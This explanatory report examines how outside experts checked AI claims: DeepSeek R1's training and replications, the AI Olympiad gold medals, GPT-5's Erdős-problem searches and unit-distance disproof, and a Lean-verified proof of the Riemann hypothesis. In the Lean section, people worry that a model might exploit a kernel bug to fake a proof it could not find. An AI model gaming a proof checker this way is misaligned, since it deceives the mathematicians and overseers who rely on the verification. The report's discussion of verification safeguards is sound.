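Outsiders also ran tests of R1 that DeepSeek did not control. On Chatbot Arena, people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Soon after its release, R1 tied for first place there with o1 and a Google model when the site adjusted for differences in style. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, and colleagues gave R1 scientific tasks such as analyzing and plotting data. Sun told Scientific American that R1 was not the most accurate model but was among the best at balancing ability with cost.

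Replicating the method was harder, because outsiders had to write their own training code and find their own problems to train on. Hugging Face, the company whose site hosts the weights, started a public project called Open-R1 to rebuild the missing pieces. Other groups tried the recipe on much smaller models. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that several saw answers grow longer during training, as R1-Zero's had. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes similar behavior in a two-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images.

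Liu and colleagues produced one of the cheapest versions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for 27 hours on eight A100 chips. It then solved 13 of the 30 problems (43.3%) on the two AIME 2024 exams, up from five before training with the same prompt format.

That result also qualifies DeepSeek's advice that other researchers use large models. DeepSeek gave this advice after trying the recipe on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and seeing no meaningful progress on AIME. But Qwen2.5-Math had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, and Liu and colleagues found that extra mathematical training also raised the level a 3-billion-parameter Llama model could reach through reinforcement learning. A model's earlier training may therefore matter as much as its size.

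These projects confirm that training with automatically checked answers can improve a model's mathematics. They do not reproduce R1, which needed a far larger model and data that DeepSeek has kept private.

### A less dramatic explanation

DeepSeek's explanation of why the recipe worked has held up less well. In the preprint, DeepSeek described self-correction as emerging during reinforcement learning. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started, 500 problems from MATH, a standard mathematics collection. They searched the answers for keywords that suggest self-reflection and also had a language model read them for it. V3-Base already wrote phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." On the same problems, R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate.

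Reinforcement learning evidently strengthened a habit that the base model already had, and DeepSeek's own figures are consistent with this. DeepSeek counted ten reflective words, including "wait," "mistake" and "but," and found that they became five to seven times as common during training, though some of the increase may come from longer answers. DeepSeek also acknowledges in the appendix that V3-Base had seen a large amount of written reasoning on the web.

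The timing of the "aha moment" may also have a mundane cause. R1-Zero used "wait" only occasionally until about step 8,000, when its use rose sharply. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, and it credits that change with a jump in both length and accuracy. This seems to conflict with its statement that the model's thinking time grew solely through "intrinsic adaptation."

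Liu and colleagues also found a flaw in GRPO that could lengthen answers without improving them. In their formulation, the algorithm divides each answer's effect by its number of tokens. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, but one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000. Each token in the longer answer receives a tenth of the penalty that each token in the shorter one does, so the model learns to favor longer wrong answers over shorter ones. Dividing by the standard deviation causes a second bias by giving extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions. It maintained accuracy and stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer.

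It is unclear how much this affected R1-Zero. The formula in the *Nature* paper treats each answer as a whole and does not divide by length, but only the training code could settle the question.

One challenge came from experiments with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, when researchers trained it with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. In theory, the model should have learned nothing from random rewards, because the advantages should cancel out over time. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse when trained the same way.

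One explanation is contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Training on random rewards might then help it retrieve memorized answers. Another explanation is that clipping blocks some updates more than others, which nudges the model toward what it already does most. Qwen mostly reasons in the style of computer code, which happens to work well. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a related account, in which clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's choices are.

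Part of the gain may also be an artifact of the prompt format. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment with similar results, but argued that an unsuitable format had probably made the starting score too low. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its usual format and 69.0% with none, a gain of 18 points without any training.

None of these explanations is complete. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment in which two versions of the OLMo-2 model were trained on exactly the same answers and random rewards. The outcomes differed, so luck in which answers received a reward can't fully explain them.

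These findings weaken the evidence from the many R1 replications that used Qwen models and older benchmarks. They matter much less for R1 itself, because DeepSeek built it on a different base model and because the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, the exam on which R1 scored 75%.

### What remains hidden

Outsiders still cannot inspect most of the data R1 learned from. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an early outside study of the model's reasoning, described its reinforcement learning data as coming "from unknown sources." The later appendix gives more detail, listing 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems and other categories, and dating the mathematics to competitions before 2023. But the public has received only samples. In the expanded preprint, DeepSeek wrote that it was releasing the data "at xxx," a placeholder for the address, and that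 it had uploaded the data as an attachment for the review. The referees may therefore have been able to examine data that other researchers cannot.

Even less is public about the text used to train V3-Base. DeepSeek describes it as ordinary web pages and e-books. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university center that studies large AI models, also quotes a company statement about proprietary data that DeepSeek licenses from third parties. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critic of the *Nature* paper proposes mandatory, structured documentation of training data and independent audits.

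The missing data matters most for the accusation that DeepSeek trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Media reports in January 2025, soon after the release, suggested that OpenAI researchers believed this. It was technically plausible, since DeepSeek's own experiments show that a model can learn well from another model's outputs. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a similar model that relied on reinforcement learning scored 47.0%.

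The referees asked whether R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek replied that it had not. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3-Base's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but said it had not included them on purpose. It also reported a control experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, a month before o1. Reinforcement learning brought that model to 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the version that Alibaba had trained by conventional methods.

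This was a clever control because the base model could not have seen o1's outputs. But it could have seen answers from older OpenAI models, and a gain in a small model doesn't show what data a large one was trained on. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure R1 had not used OpenAI examples, but he thought other labs' replications had shown that DeepSeek's method could probably work without them. His view is reasonable while the data is private.

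The cost is also only partly checkable. DeepSeek reported 147,000 hours of chip time for R1-Zero, R1 and the training examples, which comes to $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The 101,000 hours listed for R1-Zero are consistent with the reported 512 chips running for 198 hours, but outsiders cannot verify the hours themselves. The total also leaves out about $6 million for the base model, as well as the preparatory experiments on smaller models and the failed approaches that DeepSeek describes. The widely repeated figure of $300,000 therefore covers only the last stage of the work, and a newcomer would have to spend far more to develop such a model.

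### Few labs have followed

By late 2026 downloadable weights are common, and some developers release more than DeepSeek did. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI publishes intermediate versions of its model OLMo, which allowed the random-reward researchers to compare the model at different stages. It also publishes the training data, so a skeptic can search the data for a test question instead of guessing from the model's behavior whether the question was included.

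Peer review of a major model is still unusual. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have put any of their leading closed models through a process like R1's. They could do so without releasing weights, since referees can demand missing details and challenge exaggerated language in any paper, but readers would still be unable to rerun the tests.

Journals are also slow. The *Nature* paper came out eight months after R1, and if a company replaces its best model every few months, few people might still use the reviewed model by the time the review is finished. Open weights let researchers test a model without waiting for a journal. Liu and colleagues published their tests of V3-Base and R1-Zero in March 2025, six months before *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper.

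## Mathematicians as referees at the Olympiad and on the Erdős problems

Checking a model's proof requires a reader with the right training, but not access to the model's weights. Between July 2025 and May 2026, mathematicians judged three well-known claims about AI and mathematics under very different conditions.

### Two gold-medal scores

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for high school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours for three problems. They answer with written proofs worth up to seven points each, so a perfect score is 42. In July 2025, 641 students from 112 countries competed on Australia's Sunshine Coast. About a tenth of them won gold medals, and five scored 42.

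Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an AI model had scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. A year earlier, Google had needed two to three days of computation for a silver-medal score. This time its Gemini model finished within the students' time limit, the company told AFP (The Himalaya Times, 2025). OpenAI said its experimental model had also worked under the students' rules.

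The labs used different graders. According to the IMO's website, the host country supplies graders for the students, called coordinators, who agree on each mark with representatives of the student's country. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to a "problem captain" and then to the chief coordinator. The blogger vEnhance (2025), who coordinated at two recent contests, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that a marking scheme set before the exam fixes how many points each kind of partial progress earns.

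Google had the Olympiad's coordinators grade its proofs. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed its score of 35 points in a statement quoted in Dawn (2025) and said the graders had found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow." OpenAI recruited three former medalists, who graded each proof independently of one another.

Some people close to the contest doubted that any lab's solutions had gone through the full official grading process. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot. Coordinators normally keep marks consistent by consulting a confidential marking scheme and one another. In *IMO 2025*, the blogger sragavan99 (2025) called claims of "officially graded" AI solutions "misrepresentations at best," because asking a couple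 of coordinators is different from going through the people in charge. Neither writer named the companies involved. Dolinar's statement is good evidence that the organizers stood behind Google's score, but it doesn't establish how closely the grading resembled the process used for students.

The doubts matter less because both labs published their proofs. One reader who discussed the coordinator's post online went through both labs' answers to three of the problems and expected full marks for all of them, though the reader said OpenAI's answer to the fourth spent a lot of time "talking its way around in circles." The score of 35 also left little to the graders' discretion, because it came from five complete solutions and one failure, with no partial credit to decide.

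Participants in the same discussion had not seen either lab publish its prompts, and a prompt can reveal a lot about the solution. One participant said that merely including the number 6 in the prompt for the fourth problem would be cheating. Outsiders who got the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the first five problems did publish their prompts, and had given the model hints, such as a suggestion to proceed by induction.

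Dolinar cautioned that the organizers could not verify how much computing power the labs had used or whether people had helped the models. His warning applied to both Google's and OpenAI's results. The mathematician Terence Tao advised against comparing the models with one another or with the students when the AI teams had chosen their own test conditions.

### The dispute over timing

OpenAI announced its score on a Saturday, as the contest was ending, while Google waited until the following Tuesday, Australian time. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote that his company had respected the IMO board's original request that labs publish "only after the official results had been verified by independent experts" and the students had received their acclaim.

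OpenAI, however, said it had permission to publish on Saturday, according to the technology newsletter The Sizzle, which also wrote that the company had reportedly declined to join the official process earlier that year. Both accounts may be accurate, since the board could have asked participating labs to wait while someone else at the contest told OpenAI that Saturday was acceptable. But the episode exposed a poor incentive, because the lab that arranged its own grading got headlines before the lab that waited for the organizers.

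The blogger sragavan99 complained that students lost out too, because the press covered the models instead of them. The IOI, the equivalent contest in computer science, held a committee meeting that month. Its *IC 2025 Jul Minutes* (2025) record one member describing the "immense backlash" against AI companies at the IMO as a cautionary tale and saying that the main complaints were about transparency and advance notice.

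### What changed in 2026

The 2026 Olympiad, in Shanghai, had a clearer procedure for AI models, as one entrant, the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, described it. The company said that labs received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, that they had to submit answers within a time limit for the organizers to grade, and that the rules prohibited human intervention. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that Xiaohongshu and Huawei each claimed a perfect score of 42, which only seven of the 666 students achieved.

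This arrangement covered the grading. It is less clear whether anyone outside the companies watched the models work, which the organizers would have needed to enforce a ban on human help. The contest was also becoming too easy for the best models, which made their scores less useful for comparing them. Deedy Das, an investor, said he gave the same problems to four models, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and all four scored 42.

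The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a separate contest, has rules that go further. Under IOAI (2026), the ranking marks entries whose "output process" the jury has verified, using information that is public or that the company discloses in confidence. A model that the public cannot use receives a percentile for reference but no award, and only the organizers may state how the models compare with humans. Under such rules, OpenAI's experimental model could not have received a medal in 2025.

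### Ten "unsolved" problems that people had solved

The second claim concerned the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of them and offered cash for solutions to some. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a website, erdosproblems.com, that catalogs about 1,000 of them and labels each one open or solved. "Open" means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, so some of these problems may have solutions in papers he has never seen.

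In October 2025, OpenAI researchers began using GPT-5 to look for such papers. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's work on mathematics, accurately described an early success in which the model found a roughly 20-year-old solution to a problem listed as open. Mark Sellke, also at OpenAI, then reported that he and Mehtaab Sawhney had used thousands of GPT-5 queries to find solutions to ten problems "listed as open," along with partial progress on eleven others. Readers who knew about the earlier search would have understood "find" to mean finding in the literature, but others could easily think GPT-5 had worked out the proofs.

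Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, shared the news with a much larger audience, writing that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and that all of them had been open for decades. He thus presented problems listed as open in Bloom's catalog as unsolved in all of mathematics.

Bloom replied publicly that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation." He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he was unaware of a paper solving the problem, and that GPT-5 had found such papers. Hassabis called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted his post, and Bubeck apologized for his part in promoting the result, saying that the model had found only solutions already in the literature.

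The correction came quickly because Sellke had listed the problems by number and Bloom knew what his label meant. OpenAI could have avoided the error by sending Bloom one message before posting. The work was still useful, since an old solution may use different terminology or appear in a paper on another subject, and a model that finds it saves mathematicians from solving the problem again. But Weil had described the results as discoveries rather than as the product of a literature search.

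People, AI and combinations of the two solved about 50 Erdős problems in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. Several of the solutions were no harder than challenging homework, and some mathematicians began to dismiss Erdős's problems altogether. In April 2026 Bloom responded with a list of ten that mathematicians had seriously worked on for decades without solving, and an OpenAI model solved one of them the next month.

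### The unit distance conjecture

Place n points on a plane and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a line give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. For large n, a line gives n − 1 pairs and a simple square grid about 2n. In 1946 Erdős found a spacing for the grid that does slightly better:

n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for some constant c

As n grows, log log n also grows, though extremely slowly, so the extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) stands for a term that goes to zero. He eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best proven upper limit, roughly n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

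On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model's proof showed that, for infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed positive number. The proof did not give a value for δ. Within days, Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, proved in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) that δ can be 0.014.

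With that exponent, the average number of unit distances per point rises by about 1% each time the number of points doubles. The factor n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until there are more than 10^21 points. The gain is tiny in practice, but Erdős's conjecture ruled out any fixed exponent above 1. The true exponent is known only to lie between 1.014 and 1.334.

### How the construction works

Erdős's grid relies on writing one number as a sum of two squares in many ways. The grid points at distance √m from the origin are the pairs (a, b) with a² + b² = m. There are 8 when m is 5, 16 when m is 65 (5 × 13), and 32 when m is 1,105 (5 × 13 × 17). Each new prime factor that is one more than a multiple of 4 doubles the number of points. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √m turns all those distances into 1. But the primes keep getting larger, so the grid has to grow too, and the advantage fades.

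Mathematicians treat the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers belong to a number field, an extension of the ordinary fractions. In number fields of higher degree, the whole numbers form a lattice, or regular grid, in a space with more dimensions. The model's approach was to keep the primes fixed and let the degree of the field grow.

In suitable fields, a prime such as 101 splits into more factors as the degree rises. Combining these factors in different ways yields a huge number of elements with absolute value 1. The construction then projects all the lattice points inside a bounded region onto the plane. If two lattice points differ by one of those elements, their projections are exactly one unit apart.

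If a field of size f produces at most A^f points and at least B^f pairs at unit distance, for constants B > A, then the number of pairs is at least the number of points raised to the power log B / log A. That power is greater than 1 and stays the same as f grows, which contradicts the conjecture.

A and B are hard to control as the degree rises. The lattice could become too sparse, or the factors of 101 could combine into too few usable elements. Golod and Shafarevich published a theorem in 1964 that gives an infinite sequence of fields in which neither problem grows fast enough to cancel the gain. Number theorists knew the theorem well but had not applied it to this problem.

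Sawin explained why the route is easy to miss. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose one richer number field and take ever larger pieces of it. This gives Erdős's bound again for any choice of field, so nothing suggests that fields of higher degree would help. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had considered letting the degree increase but found it "a very scary dynamic."

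### How nine mathematicians came to check it

OpenAI staff gave the model the conjecture about two weeks before the announcement, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. Lijie Chen ran the model, and Sellke and Sawhney, the pair behind the October search, checked its answer. The company then privately approached outside mathematicians.

Sellke and Sawhney asked Daniel Litt, also at Toronto, to check the proof because he knew the Golod–Shafarevich construction. Litt wrote that he was soon convinced. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, heard the news from Bubeck on a video call and mistakenly thought the model had proved that Erdős was right. He spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. The next morning he was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample, which he thought might take less insight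 than a proof.

Nine of these mathematicians wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues), which gives a complete proof followed by a signed commentary from each author. Not all nine refereed the proof in detail. Gowers wrote that he lacked the background in number theory to assess the argument closely, and commented on what it meant for AI instead. Still, OpenAI had chosen the group well, since it included specialists in the number theory behind the proof as well as Noga Alon, a leading expert on problems of this kind.

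The group also rebuilt the argument, which is a more demanding check than reading it. The model had used several primes and a more awkward sequence of fields. Victor Wang suggested a simpler sequence, and Sawin realized that one prime was enough. The new proof takes about five pages, and the group calls part of the original "unnecessarily subtle." Bloom still judged the original "completely valid." Wang said that if the final version had been longer, the participants might have been less willing to check the details.

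Their simplified proof gave a δ of about 6 × 10^−38. With an exponent that small, doubling the number of pairs per point would take a number of points about 5 × 10^36 digits long. Sawin raised δ to 0.014 by tightening every step. The day after the announcement, someone asked on the website MathOverflow for the best exponent, and by June contributors had posted data sets intended to improve it. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites these data sets. OpenAI had not picked these people, and they needed nobody's permission because the proof was published.

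### What the nine could not judge

The proof they received had been edited. Alon and colleagues say in a footnote that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the presentation using Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Scientific American reported that no outside expert had seen the original output. The experts had seen an edited version of the model's train of thought, which OpenAI released to the public only in abridged form.

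Editing the record of the model's thoughts doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it limits what anyone can infer about how the model found the proof. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, observed that the model spent most of its thoughts trying to build a counterexample, and suggested that it might have good intuition or a willingness to try long shots. But the share of such thoughts in an edited record depends on what the editors cut.

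OpenAI also said that the model had solved the problem autonomously, and that nobody had trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. Gowers repeated that no human had intervened after the model received the problem. He and his co-authors could not have confirmed that from a polished proof and an edited train of thought. They would have needed the exact prompts and complete session logs.

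OpenAI also disclosed little about failed attempts. It tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but its announcement did not give the size of the collection or the results on the other problems. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard warned in her commentary that one success does not show how often AI has "claimed to have a proof of something and been wrong." OpenAI did publish how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing power, but outsiders could not repeat those measurements because the model was internal.

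A test with a fixed set of problems avoids this difficulty because every failure counts. In June 2026, the best model in one such test, First Proof, solved six of ten problems that the models had not seen before (Castelvecchi 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*).

The nine mathematicians disagreed about how impressive the discovery was. Wood believed that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the model's. Gowers proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. For this proof, he suggested "look for a counterexample," then "take the best known construction and generalize it," then a hint about fields of increasing degree. He thought more hints might be needed but guessed that the total was fairly short. Tsimerman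 replied in effect that a finished proof always looks obvious. His view deserves extra weight because he had tried the problem and failed, and because Wood's claim can no longer be tested on people who don't know the answer.

Novelty was easier to judge here than in October. Specialists had worked on the conjecture for decades, so an earlier disproof would have been hard to overlook. Some ideas in the proof were not new, and Wood complained that the model's paper failed to credit closely related work. She told Scientific American that a person who knew those results and didn't cite them would be guilty of "professional malpractice." Wang thought the model's train of thought probably showed it drawing on one group's papers. Outsiders can't trace such influences with much confidence without the training data, a difficulty Mossel raised about AI discoveries in general.

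### Comparing the procedures

| Claim | Who judged it | Who chose the judges | What they could examine | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Olympiad score | Olympiad coordinators | The organizers | Finished proofs | Grading, then announcement |
| OpenAI's Olympiad score | Three former medalists | OpenAI | Finished proofs | Grading, then announcement |
| Ten Erdős problems | Bloom | Nobody; he objected on his own | The public posts and the problem numbers | Announcement, then correction |
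| Unit distance disproof | Nine mathematicians | OpenAI | An edited proof and an edited train of thought | Review, then announcement |

Google's Olympiad result had the most independent checking. The unit distance disproof had less independent checking but is at least as secure, because OpenAI published the proof and mathematicians rebuilt it. When the work is public, a lab gains little by choosing friendly referees, since any other expert can expose a mistake. The companion paper was also written without OpenAI's direct involvement, lists no funding from the company, and includes criticism of its model.

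The choice of referees matters more when readers rely on experts for questions a proof can't settle, such as how original the work is or what it implies about AI. A lab that recruits experts privately can also choose not to disclose an error they find, so the public may see only the favorable reviews. An Olympiad makes this harder if labs commit to entering before they see the problems and the organizers publish every score. The labs and organizers had no such arrangement in 2025. The coordinator's post pointed out that students' marks are published even when they score zero on a problem.

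Expert attention is also scarce. Tao has described a growing "proof indigestion," in which AI produces and verifies proofs faster than people can understand and explain them. When a lab releases a proof in Lean, a computer can check it but can't explain the idea or recognize an uncredited source. Nine prominent mathematicians were willing to do that work for one of Erdős's favorite problems, but OpenAI didn't ask the person who kept the list about the ten obscure ones in October.

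## The Riemann hypothesis proof, released as code anyone can check

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI had recruited specialists to read its disproof of the unit distance conjecture before announcing it, whereas Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. By the next day dozens of people had checked the code, which they could do without understanding the argument.

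### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software works correctly, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts, and mathematicians later adopted it. A theorem in Lean consists of a name, a statement and a proof:

```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The name here is `add_swap`. The rest of the first line is the statement that a + b equals b + a for any natural numbers a and b. The proof follows the `:=` sign and cites a theorem from Lean's library. If someone changed the end of the statement to `b + a + 1`, Lean would report an error, because the cited theorem doesn't prove that. Longer proofs work the same way, with each theorem citing earlier ones. Most of them build on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that volunteers maintain.

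Lean also includes many tools that search for proofs or fill in missing steps, and some of those tools have bugs. Users don't have to trust them, because a small program called the kernel checks every step of the finished proof against fixed logical rules. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that Lean's developers also recommend exporting important proofs and running them through kernels other people wrote, since two separate programs are unlikely to share a bug.

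Every proof rests on axioms, which are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones, and ordinary mathematics uses all of them. One of them, `Classical.choice`, lets an author pick an element from any nonempty collection. An author can also add other axioms or skip a step with the placeholder `sorry`, but the command `#print axioms` reveals both. On a Lean forum, Rute (2025) wrote that each added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust."

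A prank by a security company shows why people should read that list. The company found a Lean function for cutting pieces out of text that returned two different results for the same input. Under the function's logical definition, a piece taken from an extremely distant position was empty, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Together, these results imply that an empty text equals a nonempty one, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used this to "prove" Fermat's theorem, and Lean displayed its usual check marks. The kernel had no bug. The fake proof depended on a fourth axiom, which lets Lean accept its compiler's results as true, and `#print axioms` listed it.

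### What Alpöge and Claude proved

The zeta function begins as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum has a finite value only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers in a standard way. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which they call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that every other zero has real part 1/2. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out, and the hypothesis puts the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution.

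Three months before the proof, Claude had made partial progress on the hypothesis. An Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version to "take a real stab" at it, and the model's first 650 ideas failed. On a second attempt, about 60 copies of the model worked for a day and a half and proved that at least 67.2% of the nontrivial zeros lie on Riemann's line, up from 41.6%. Anthropic published a paper, a Lean proof and detailed transcripts, and said it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

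Alpöge's November note describes a different approach. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the note's timeline runs from October 6 to November 16 and that the argument derives from Stepanov's method, which was used to prove an analogue of the hypothesis for certain curves. That method uses polynomials that vanish many times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times, so the proof instead uses a long chain of constructions called theta lifts.

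*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into three stages. The first, by far the hardest, uses the theta lifts and other modern number theory to put an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes. The limit is roughly the square root of x and holds at every point x in intervals that can start as late as one likes. The second stage rules out zeros with real part greater than 1/2, because such a zero would make the sums exceed the limit. The third stage uses a symmetry of the zeta function. Any nontrivial zero to the left of Riemann's line would have a mirror image to the right, where the second stage has ruled out zeros, so all nontrivial zeros must lie on the line.

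The release had 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments to guide a human reader. Claude had also drafted a prose version with Alpöge, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it. Anthropic had already released code on this scale in September, when it published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with about 13 million lines. But Andrew Wiles had proved that theorem in the 1990s, so readers could turn to his papers for the ideas.

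### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formal mathematics, published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. Torres (2026) summarizes them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*: Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

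The formal statement was the easiest part to trust, because Alpöge didn't write it. He used Mathlib's existing definition, which came out of a project by David Loeffler and Michael Stoll that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. It is short enough to print, with an explanation after each pair of dashes:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ)                           -- for every complex number s,
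    (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)           -- if zeta is zero at s,
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))  -- and s is not -2, -4, -6, ...,
    (_ : s ≠ 1),                      -- and s is not 1,
    s.re = 1 / 2                      -- then its real part is 1/2
```

The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. The condition that s is not 1 excludes it. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, Loeffler's first version lacked this condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the risk. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to the real zeta function. The value isn't 0, so the condition makes no difference, but the episode shows how closely experts had read this definition long before anyone offered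 a proof.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began compiling the code on release day and posted his results as they came in. The times below are from Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

| Time on November 20 (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors |
| About 18:17 | Lean's own kernel, file by file | All accepted |
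| 19:05 | nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust | Accepted the full proof |
| 21:19 | con-leche, another separate kernel | Accepted the full proof |
| 21:19 | con-leche, comparing statements | All five main theorems matched |
| About 21:55 | lean4lean, another separate kernel | All files accepted, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit |

Compiling is a weak test by itself, because a release could include an altered copy of Mathlib in which "RiemannHypothesis" means something trivial. Sutherland therefore confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. Lean users also wrote a "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorems without proving them. Two separate tools, Comparator and con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly those statements.

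Buzzard's question about bugs was more pressing than it would have been a year earlier. Breitner, who wrote con-leche, says few serious kernel bugs had turned up before 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might use such a bug to fake a proof it couldn't find. Breitner has not seen a model do this unless someone asked it to, but he started work on a safer checker in July. Con-leche comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, and that proof assumes only standard set theory.

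Sutherland compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the text-cutting bug behind the fake proof of Fermat's theorem. But the axiom list shows that the Riemann proof used only the three standard axioms, so it could not have relied on the same trick.

On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) went through each of Buzzard's questions and declared "full confidence" in the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same export file. The statement listed Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted this file, but Maier reported that the kernel's run was still going the next morning. The discrepancy is minor because the kernel had already accepted every file separately.

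On November 25 Luke Sernau, with Anthropic colleagues and Claude, released a much shorter version of the proof, which made the remaining checks easier. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he ran it through Comparator and six kernels, and that all of them accepted it after a five-hour run.

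Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming assistant. This apparent conflict of interest matters little, because they published their logs and anyone with a powerful enough machine can repeat the runs. Sutherland's fastest recipe takes under four minutes on 64 processor threads and requires about 50 gigabytes of memory. That is far less computing power than it takes to retrain AlphaChip or run R1.

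### The lines a person still has to read

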